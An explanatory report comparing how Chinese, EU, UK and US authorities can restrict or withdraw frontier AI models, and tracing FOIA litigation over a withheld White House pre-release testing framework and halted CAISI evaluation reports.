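The enforcement powers took effect on schedule, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) confirmed the next day. EU lawmakers had postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but they did not delay the enforcement powers. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act.

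No order to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93 has become public. The Commission may be limited more by its capacity than by its legal power. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The Commission also depends heavily on others to tell it about problems. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao [高], 2026). The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers.

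Italy's data protection authority has acted much faster under privacy law. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. In January 2025 the authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data, found the reply unsatisfactory and ordered a similar restriction two days after asking. But the authority had to base these orders on privacy violations, and a model that is good at hacking does not necessarily break privacy law.

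#### The EU's own is-informed letter

Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821 lets a national authority, such as Germany's export office, inform a company that it needs a licence for an item on no control list. The authority must conclude that the item is or may be intended for one of these uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them
- certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo
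- parts for military goods that someone exported without permission

The military ground covers only putting an item into weapons or other listed military goods, and using equipment or unfinished products to make such goods. A foreign intelligence service's use of a model to break into networks might not meet that definition, so a European official could not simply copy Lutnick's letter. Article 5 separately covers surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

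API access raises much the same dispute in the EU as in the United States. The EU regulation treats "making available" software or technology in electronic form to people outside the EU as an export. A German company that let a customer in Dubai download its model's weights would clearly be exporting them. The case is harder if the customer only receives replies, although a reply could itself be controlled technology, because the EU list includes some technology for developing "intrusion software".

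The regulation has no general rule on deemed exports, so letting a Chinese engineer work with model weights in Paris is not an export merely because of the engineer's nationality. National authorities do not normally publish Article 4 letters, and none about an AI model has become public.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's export rules come from the Export Control Order 2008 and an older EU dual-use regulation that Britain kept after leaving the Union. The Export Control Joint Unit, in the Department for Business and Trade, can inform a company that it needs a licence for an unlisted item because of the item's intended use, such as in weapons of mass destruction or for military purposes in an embargoed country.

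In 2022 the government widened the military ground to cover items intended for the armed forces, police or security services of such countries, and it added China to the list for this purpose. The wider control applies only when officials inform the exporter, so it works much like an is-informed letter. It also suits a hacking model better than the EU's definition does. The government presented it as a case-by-case power over proposed exports, which would make it hard to use against every foreign customer at once.

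The rules cover software and technology that a company sends abroad electronically. They do not settle whether a customer who only uses an API has received software or technology. They generally do not restrict the transfer of technology to a foreign person inside Britain, except where it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A company that knowingly evades a licence requirement faces serious criminal penalties, and individuals face up to ten years in prison. Officials must give reasons for refusing a licence, and the company has 28 days to appeal to the department.

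#### The National Security and Investment Act

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review, block or reverse deals that threaten national security. It covers purchases of companies and of assets, including software, source code and algorithms. A minister can call in a deal for review if they reasonably suspect that someone has gained or is about to gain control of such an asset, and that this creates or could create a risk. The minister can impose an interim order during the review and make a final order after it.

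The Act can apply to technology even without a company takeover. In 2022, the government used it to block a deal in which the University of Manchester had agreed to license vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A British developer that planned to license its weights to a foreign laboratory could expect a similar review.

The Act is much less suited to sales of API access. Under section 9, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets them use it, or use it more than before. A government lawyer could argue that a business acquires such a right when it subscribes to a model. But the Act excludes most purchases by individuals for private use, and ministers would have to assess each business contract as a separate deal. In their policy statement, ministers say they expect to call in asset deals much less often than company takeovers.

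There is no public case of ministers using either law to restrict a frontier model. Ministers must publish notices of final orders under the 2021 Act, but export letters are private, so the lack of public cases is better evidence that they have made no such order than that they have sent no such letter. Neither law lets ministers stop a British company from selling a model to British customers on the grounds that the model is dangerous. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it depends on agreements with developers for access to unreleased ones.

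### From Tuesday to Friday

Suppose that on a Tuesday, a developer with its offices and servers in Hangzhou, Paris or London starts selling a model by API to businesses at home and abroad. That evening, government testers find that the model can break into hospital networks. Officials want it offline by Friday, but the developer refuses to withdraw it.

**Hangzhou.** The CAC could call in the company's managers on Wednesday and tell them to stop the service. If they refused, its formal power would depend on what the company had done wrong. The easiest basis for a suspension would be a public launch without the required filing. If the model had passed its filing, or the company sold only to selected businesses, the CAC would have to find another breach. An informal instruction would meet the deadline, but a fully formal penalty probably would not, because a company facing an order to suspend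 business normally has five working days to request a hearing.

The Ministry of Commerce would regulate service to foreign customers. It could send the company an Article 12 notice the same day, saying that the service may endanger national security and interests. This would be hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's assurance about APIs, but that assurance concerns the catalogue and does not limit the Export Control Law. If the ministry then refused a licence, the company could ask for an administrative review, whose result is final. It could also challenge a CAC suspension in court, but the suspension would normally stay in force during the case.

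**Paris.** The AI Office could demand documents on Wednesday and start a structured dialogue. To order a withdrawal by Friday, the Commission would have to skip the ten-day hearing on grounds of urgency, and a demonstrated ability to attack hospitals is about as strong a ground as it could have. The Commission would still need a written decision explaining why a stricter filter or a limit on new accounts would not be enough, and 36 evaluators would have only three days to produce the evidence.

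If it succeeded, customers throughout the EU would lose access, while those in Toronto and Dubai could keep theirs. The French export authority could immediately send an Article 4 letter covering the Toronto and Dubai customers, but only with evidence of a covered weapons or military use. A general fear of attacks on hospitals would not be enough.

In the United Kingdom, the Export Control Joint Unit could write to the company on Wednesday about particular customers in China or another embargoed country, though the company could fairly argue that API access is not an export. If a customer worried ministers, they could call in that customer's contract under the 2021 Act and impose an interim order the same day. Neither step would cut off a British hospital or most other customers. The government would have to persuade the developer to stop the whole service by Friday.

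| Power | Who acts, and on what finding | Notice to the developer | Appeal | What officials must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI rules | The CAC, for a serious breach or a refusal to correct one | Normally notice and a chance to request a hearing | Administrative review or court | No specific duty under the generative AI rules |
| China, Article 12 notice | The export control authorities, if an export may endanger national security and interests | The notice itself | Administrative review of a licence refusal, with a final result | Nothing under Article 12 |
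| EU, Article 93 | The Commission, if withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | At least ten working days to respond, unless urgent | EU General Court | Nothing under Article 93 itself |
| EU, Article 4 letter | A national authority, if there is a covered weapons or military use | The letter itself | National procedures and courts | Nothing under Article 4 |
| UK, export end-use control | The Export Control Joint Unit, if there is a covered weapons, military or security use | The letter itself | Departmental appeal against a licence refusal, and judicial review | No notice of the letter |
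| UK, 2021 Act | A minister, on reasonable suspicion of a deal that may threaten national security | A call-in notice, with any interim order | Judicial review, normally within 28 days | A notice of any final order, but not of an interim one |

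## Checking what the public record shows

Officials in China, the EU and the UK can keep most of their notices to developers private, and Commerce did not publish its June letter to Anthropic. An outsider usually learns about a directive from a news report or from the company, and either account may be incomplete. To check it, a reader can ask four questions:

1. What document should exist?
2. Who holds it?
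3. Does the law let the holder publish it?
4. What other traces should the event leave?

Looking for the underlying document often shows whether the government issued a directive or made a request. A directive needs legal authority, which officials normally cite in writing. If a newspaper reports that the government "ordered" a developer to delay a model, but a week later nobody has mentioned a letter, a rule or a statute, it was probably a request. This test can fail, because section 744.22 of the EAR does not require BIS to put its notice in writing.

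Who holds a record matters because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, covers agencies but not the president's closest aides. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) accepts requests for its own records but not for those of the White House Office, according to its *FOIA and Legal* page. The aides' records become open to FOIA requests only five years after the president leaves office. FOIA does not apply to companies either, but a developer that receives a letter can normally publish it.

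| Action | Document that should exist | Who can release it | Other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation or executive order | Text in the Federal Register | Already public | Law firms' client notes, public comments |
| Letter requiring an export licence | Letter, or notes of a call | The recipient, since BIS normally refuses | Sudden loss of access, company statement, investor filing |
| Export licence | Application and licence | The applicant, since BIS normally refuses | Some foreign customers regain access |
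| Exclusion from federal contracts | Written finding and notice to the supplier | The supplier, the agency or a court | Instructions to contractors, a lawsuit |
| Request to delay a release | Perhaps an e-mail, perhaps nothing | The company or the agency | A late launch, a short list of first customers |

### Ranking the traces

Some kinds of evidence are better than others, roughly in this order:

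1. Official text gives the exact wording, though officials may not have followed it.
2. A court filing may include the disputed documents, and the other side can answer it.
3. Witnesses risk prison if they lie under oath or to Congress, but they can still choose what to leave out.
4. A leaked letter that reporters have published or seen gives some of the original wording.
5. A company statement comes from someone who was involved and has an interest in how the story sounds.
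6. An anonymous report may be accurate, but readers cannot judge what the source knew or wanted.

A leaked text is better than a company's summary. For example, the passages reporters quoted from the June letter contained a broader order than the one Anthropic described.

Court filings need more care than their official status suggests, because a complaint contains one side's allegations. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy wrote that Commerce had ordered Anthropic to suspend both models within 90 minutes, citing in a footnote the complaint by Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order. Protect Democracy then repeated the figure in its own complaint, so the two complaints are not independent sources for it. The more detailed press accounts tie the deadline to an earlier phone call, not to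 the letter.

A declaration is stronger evidence. In the same case, the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026) describes the group's dealings with the agencies from her own knowledge and the group's records, and a knowingly false statement in it would be perjury.

Sometimes the only available evidence is anonymous reporting. Sources told Axios that the White House's testing framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The two accounts are compatible, but they may not be independent because both come from people who knew about the same White House meetings.

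An anonymous report becomes much more credible when a better source later confirms it. Axios, citing unnamed sources, first reported the request to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI later confirmed it in its own announcement.

### Why export letters and licences stay private

Section 4820(h) of title 50, part of ECRA, requires Commerce to withhold information it obtains through licence applications, reporting duties, investigations and its other work under the Act. The section expressly covers licence applications, licences, requests for BIS's advice, and BIS's answers. Commerce can release the information only if the Secretary determines that doing so is in the national interest.

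There are good reasons for this rule. A developer's licence application could name its customers and describe how it protects its weights, and companies would tell BIS less if competitors could read the file. But the rule also keeps the public from seeing how BIS treats different companies. For example, a developer that waits six months for a licence cannot look up whether a rival got one faster.

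FOIA's Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold records that another statute protects, if that statute is strict enough. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3*, one court ruled that a statute did not qualify because it kept information confidential unless an agency head found that withholding it was "contrary to the national interest". The statute was an older export law, and the D.C. Circuit decided the case, *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps*, in 1978. ECRA also has a national-interest clause, but it is easier to defend under Exemption 3 because it lists particular kinds of information that Commerce must withhold.

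A federal judge in Washington accepted the present version on 7 April 2026. The law firm Husch Blackwell had asked for BIS's final proposals to add foreign companies to a list of restricted buyers. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), the judge rejected the firm's reading of section 4820(h). The judge also held that when Exemption 3 covers a record, the agency need not separate out and release the harmless passages.

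It is less certain that section 4820(h) covers a letter like the one to Anthropic, because the section protects information that Commerce has obtained, and Commerce wrote the letter itself. But the proposals that Husch Blackwell wanted were also government documents, so a requester would probably get the same answer. Protect Democracy did not ask for the June letters, so its case will not settle the question.

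Congress has a better route to protected information, because Commerce must give it to a committee with jurisdiction if the committee's chair or senior minority member asks. The committee can publish confidential material only if the full committee finds that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest.

Investors may also learn about a letter before the public does. A listed company must tell them about events that could seriously affect its business, which is why Nvidia disclosed its 2022 notice. Anthropic had no such duty in June because its shares did not trade publicly. Protect Democracy notes in its complaint that two leading AI companies are reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. If they do, future letters to them will be harder to keep private.

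### Protect Democracy's request

Three sources told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026) that the White House planned to share details of its finished testing framework only with participating companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026).

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical FOIA requests to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's text, its legal authority, and the names of the companies involved or under consideration. It also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, along with its legal authority and the names of the companies involved.

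An agency normally has 20 working days to answer. Protect Democracy asked for faster treatment because officials might review several new models before an ordinary request was finished. The agencies had ten days to decide whether to speed things up:

- ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources".
- BIS and the Treasury did not reply in time.
- OSTP told the group to deliver its request another way, which it did on 25 August.

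ONCD did have a backlog, with 144 overdue requests in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). However, it received only 13 new requests that quarter and processed 110, a pace that could clear the backlog in about four months. The problem at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) may simply have been that it does not open attachments sent to its FOIA address. Putting the text of a request in the e-mail itself would avoid this.

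On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington (*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, No. 1:26-cv-03064). It also asked for a preliminary injunction, with supporting declarations from people including Justin Hendrix and Senator Josh Becker, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its draft order proposed that the agencies finish searching by 15 September and produce the records by 30 September, along with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it (Protect Democracy, 2026).

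Such injunctions are hard to get. In April another judge in the same court had denied one to the watchdog group American Oversight, which wanted Justice Department training documents before a former attorney general's testimony. According to FOIA Advisor, the judge found no reason to think the documents would become stale if they arrived later. Protect Democracy had a stronger argument on that point, because developers release new models every few weeks or months.

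#### The September records

OSTP released 132 pages in mid-September, almost all of them blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus received a copy from Protect Democracy. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages showed little except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

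On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners who get early access to models, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It had dropped its broader requests for the names of companies taking part in the framework and in GOLD EAGLE.

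After this compromise, ONCD answered for all four agencies in a letter of 30 October and withheld every record they had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite the September agreement. But an agreement on what to search for does not necessarily stop the government from claiming exemptions afterwards.

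### What the index reveals

The index covers 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the most detailed published account of the index.

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
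| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified national security information, and Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Exemption 5 covers privileged government communications, such as legal advice and discussions before a decision. For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, not export law.

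Even without the records, the index confirms that a finished framework exists. Its title and date match the official's statement that it was ready by the deadline. At seven pages, the framework probably leaves many details to other documents or to officials' judgement.

The 28 messages, 27 e-mails and a letter from Commerce, are more revealing. The government says the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that ONCD received. This suggests that developers submitted possible customers and officials told them which ones could have early access. It is good evidence that Sam Altman's memo to OpenAI's staff described the GPT-5.6 preview accurately.

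The earliest message is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview began, so officials were already clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The latest message is from 17 September, ten weeks after GPT-5.6's general release. That supports Protect Democracy's allegation that reviews continued with later models, though some messages could concern new partners for an older model that was still restricted.

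One of the 28, the Commerce letter, may already be partly known. It could be Lutnick's letter of 26 June about Mythos 5, although the index refers to access before release and Anthropic had already released that model once.

Looking for public copies of a withheld record is worthwhile. In a case against the CIA, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that 19 documents the agency had withheld in full were already public. The requester had filed versions of them in the case. The judge ordered the CIA to produce the documents and justify any remaining redactions.

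The draft order from May is the only record the government listed in response to the request for legal authority. It includes a discussion in which ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, address authorities. The government may have a separate legal memo that the search missed. But nothing in the index so far indicates that officials identified a statute for the programmes after Trump signed the order, which cites none.

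The index also has no entry for GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Either officials gave companies no written terms, or the agencies did not search in the right place. Protect Democracy could ask the judge to require a fuller account of the search.

### Was the framework classified?

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy took this as an acknowledgement that the framework was unclassified, which The Next Web had also reported. The group said in its complaint that it was not asking for the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

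In October the government nevertheless claimed Exemption 1 for the whole framework. Officials wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". An agency can use this exemption only if the information is properly classified under an executive order, so the claim conflicts with the ordinary meaning of the August remark.

The official may have been speaking loosely about government records in general. An anonymous remark to a reporter is also weak evidence in court, because judges usually require an official, documented disclosure before they rule that the government has given up its right to keep something secret.

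Another possibility is that someone classified the framework after August. Executive Order 13526, the main order on classification, lets an agency do this even after receiving a FOIA request. But the agency must decide document by document, and its head, deputy head or a designated senior official must personally take part in the decision or direct it. Protect Democracy could ask who made that decision and when.

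Alternatively, only part of the document might be classified, such as a passage about the NSA's tests. The government would then normally have to release the rest, unless another exemption covered it. ONCD says it found nothing it could reasonably separate from the exempt material.

The framework seems more likely to have been classified in part, or later, than in full from the start. If all of it had been classified on 3 August, the official could have cited that as the reason for keeping it private. Officials also discussed the framework with companies the next day. They can share classified information with cleared employees, but the official had said the administration was engaging with "many more" partners than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A fully classified text would have been awkward to use in those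 discussions.

### What a judge might release

Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and no later ruling has been reported. The government has better arguments for exempting some of the records than others.

The government has the strongest case for withholding the May draft, because Trump signed a different version and the draft includes a discussion with government lawyers, which Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act ordinarily protects. A judge might still order the release of any factual passages that do not reveal privileged advice.

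The trusted partners' names are harder to judge. Customer lists are not trade secrets under the D.C. Circuit's definition, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*. But the exemption also protects other confidential commercial information, and many companies keep their customers' names private. In March 2026 a judge in Washington held that confidentiality depends on how the particular company treats the information, not on what its industry usually does. The case concerned crash reports from carmakers, and the judge accepted some of Tesla's claims because Tesla had supplied its own evidence. ONCD may therefore need a statement from each AI lab, and a lab that has publicly named a partner would have trouble calling that name confidential.

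Protect Democracy can also argue that the final list records a government decision. If OpenAI proposed 30 customers and officials cleared 20, the government chose those 20. The judge could protect the names but order the release of the dates, the number of partners and any reasons officials gave.

Protect Democracy has its strongest claim to the framework itself. Exemption 5 protects the discussions that lead to a policy much more than it protects the finished policy, and officials had already shared the framework with companies. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge in the same court rejected that privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had distributed widely inside the government.

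The Exemption 3 claim matters because the Husch Blackwell ruling would let an agency withhold a whole record once that exemption applies. The 2015 cybersecurity law protects threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. A framework that officials wrote does not obviously fit either description, though it might contain some information from the labs.

Exemption 1 is still a serious obstacle. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, and the Husch Blackwell judge accepted BIS's warnings about revealing intelligence targets and enforcement priorities. But in a 2025 case about intelligence records, summarised by the Department of Justice (2025), a judge found the government's explanation "little more than boilerplate" because it did not describe the general contents of the pages. ONCD has given the framework's title and length, but a judge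 may also want to know what damage releasing the seven pages, which describe a voluntary procedure, could cause.

The judge can also read the records privately before deciding. With only 60 pages, that would take an afternoon.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

Disclosing the framework would show how officials review models, but not what they found. CAISI holds much of that evidence. According to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross cited national security in telling CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. That is a weak source, but it agrees with the Wall Street Journal's earlier story. The instruction is not public.

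Security is a plausible reason to withhold some findings, since a report explaining exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards would help attackers. CAISI could leave out those details and still publish which abilities it tested, how the model compared with others, and whether its safeguards improved. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing the performance and security of DeepSeek's models with those of American models.

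The halt makes the government's main claims about the June order very difficult to check. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether Fable was unusually dangerous in early June or how much safer it was by the end of the month.

When Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to share models with CAISI, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking releases but that their reviews could shape how and when models reached the public. Published results would help show whether the reviews have had that effect.

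### What is public in each case

The table covers the main directives and requests about AI models and chips discussed above. "Technical evidence" means test results or other evidence of the danger officials wanted to address. Outcomes are usually public because customers notice when a product disappears or returns. Technical evidence is the hardest to find, even when a company has confirmed everything else.

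| Directive or request | Text | Legal basis | Technical evidence | Outcome | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS letters to Nvidia, 2022 and 2025 | No, only Nvidia's summaries | Partly | No | Yes | Nvidia's investor filings |
| Reports from developers under the 2023 executive order | Yes | Yes | No, the reports are private | Yes, Trump revoked the order | Federal Register |
| BIS rules on AI software, weights and chips, 2020 to 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly, in BIS's explanations | Yes | Federal Register |
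| Pentagon designations and Trump's ban on Anthropic, 2026 | Yes for the posts, largely through the courts for the designations | Yes for the designations, none in the posts | A slim record | Yes, though litigation continues | The California and D.C. Circuit rulings |
| CAISI testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | No, only announcements | Voluntary agreements | Little | Partly | NIST |
| Call asking Anthropic to withdraw its models, 12 June | No | None known | No | Yes | Axios |
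| Commerce letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Partly, in press quotations | Yes, in press quotations | Partly, from people who read Amazon's report | Yes | News Times for the text, Anthropic for the outcome |
| Commerce letter restoring Mythos 5, 26 June | Partly, without the full list of organisations | Partly | No | Yes | Axios |
| Commerce letter lifting all controls, 30 June | Partly, without the detailed commitments | Partly | CAISI's conclusion, not its tests | Yes | Anthropic for the outcome, Spencer Fane for the commitments |
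| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June | No | None claimed | OpenAI's tests, not the government's | Yes | OpenAI for the release, Axios for the officials' role |
| Testing framework under Executive Order 14409 | The order, but not the framework | The order cites no statute | No, the benchmarks are classified | Partly | Federal Register for the order, Bot Mutiny for the index |
| GOLD EAGLE | An announcement, but no terms | The order, but no statute | No | Little | White House |
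| Italian orders on ChatGPT and DeepSeek, 2023 and 2025 | Yes | Yes, privacy law | Partly | Yes | The Italian data protection authority |
| Chinese instructions on Nvidia chips, 2025 and 2026 | No | None known | No | Partly | Financial Times and Reuters |
| China's duty to register technology exports, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | China's Ministry of Commerce |
| British order on the University of Manchester's technology, 2022 | A public notice | Yes | No | Yes | The UK government's notice |
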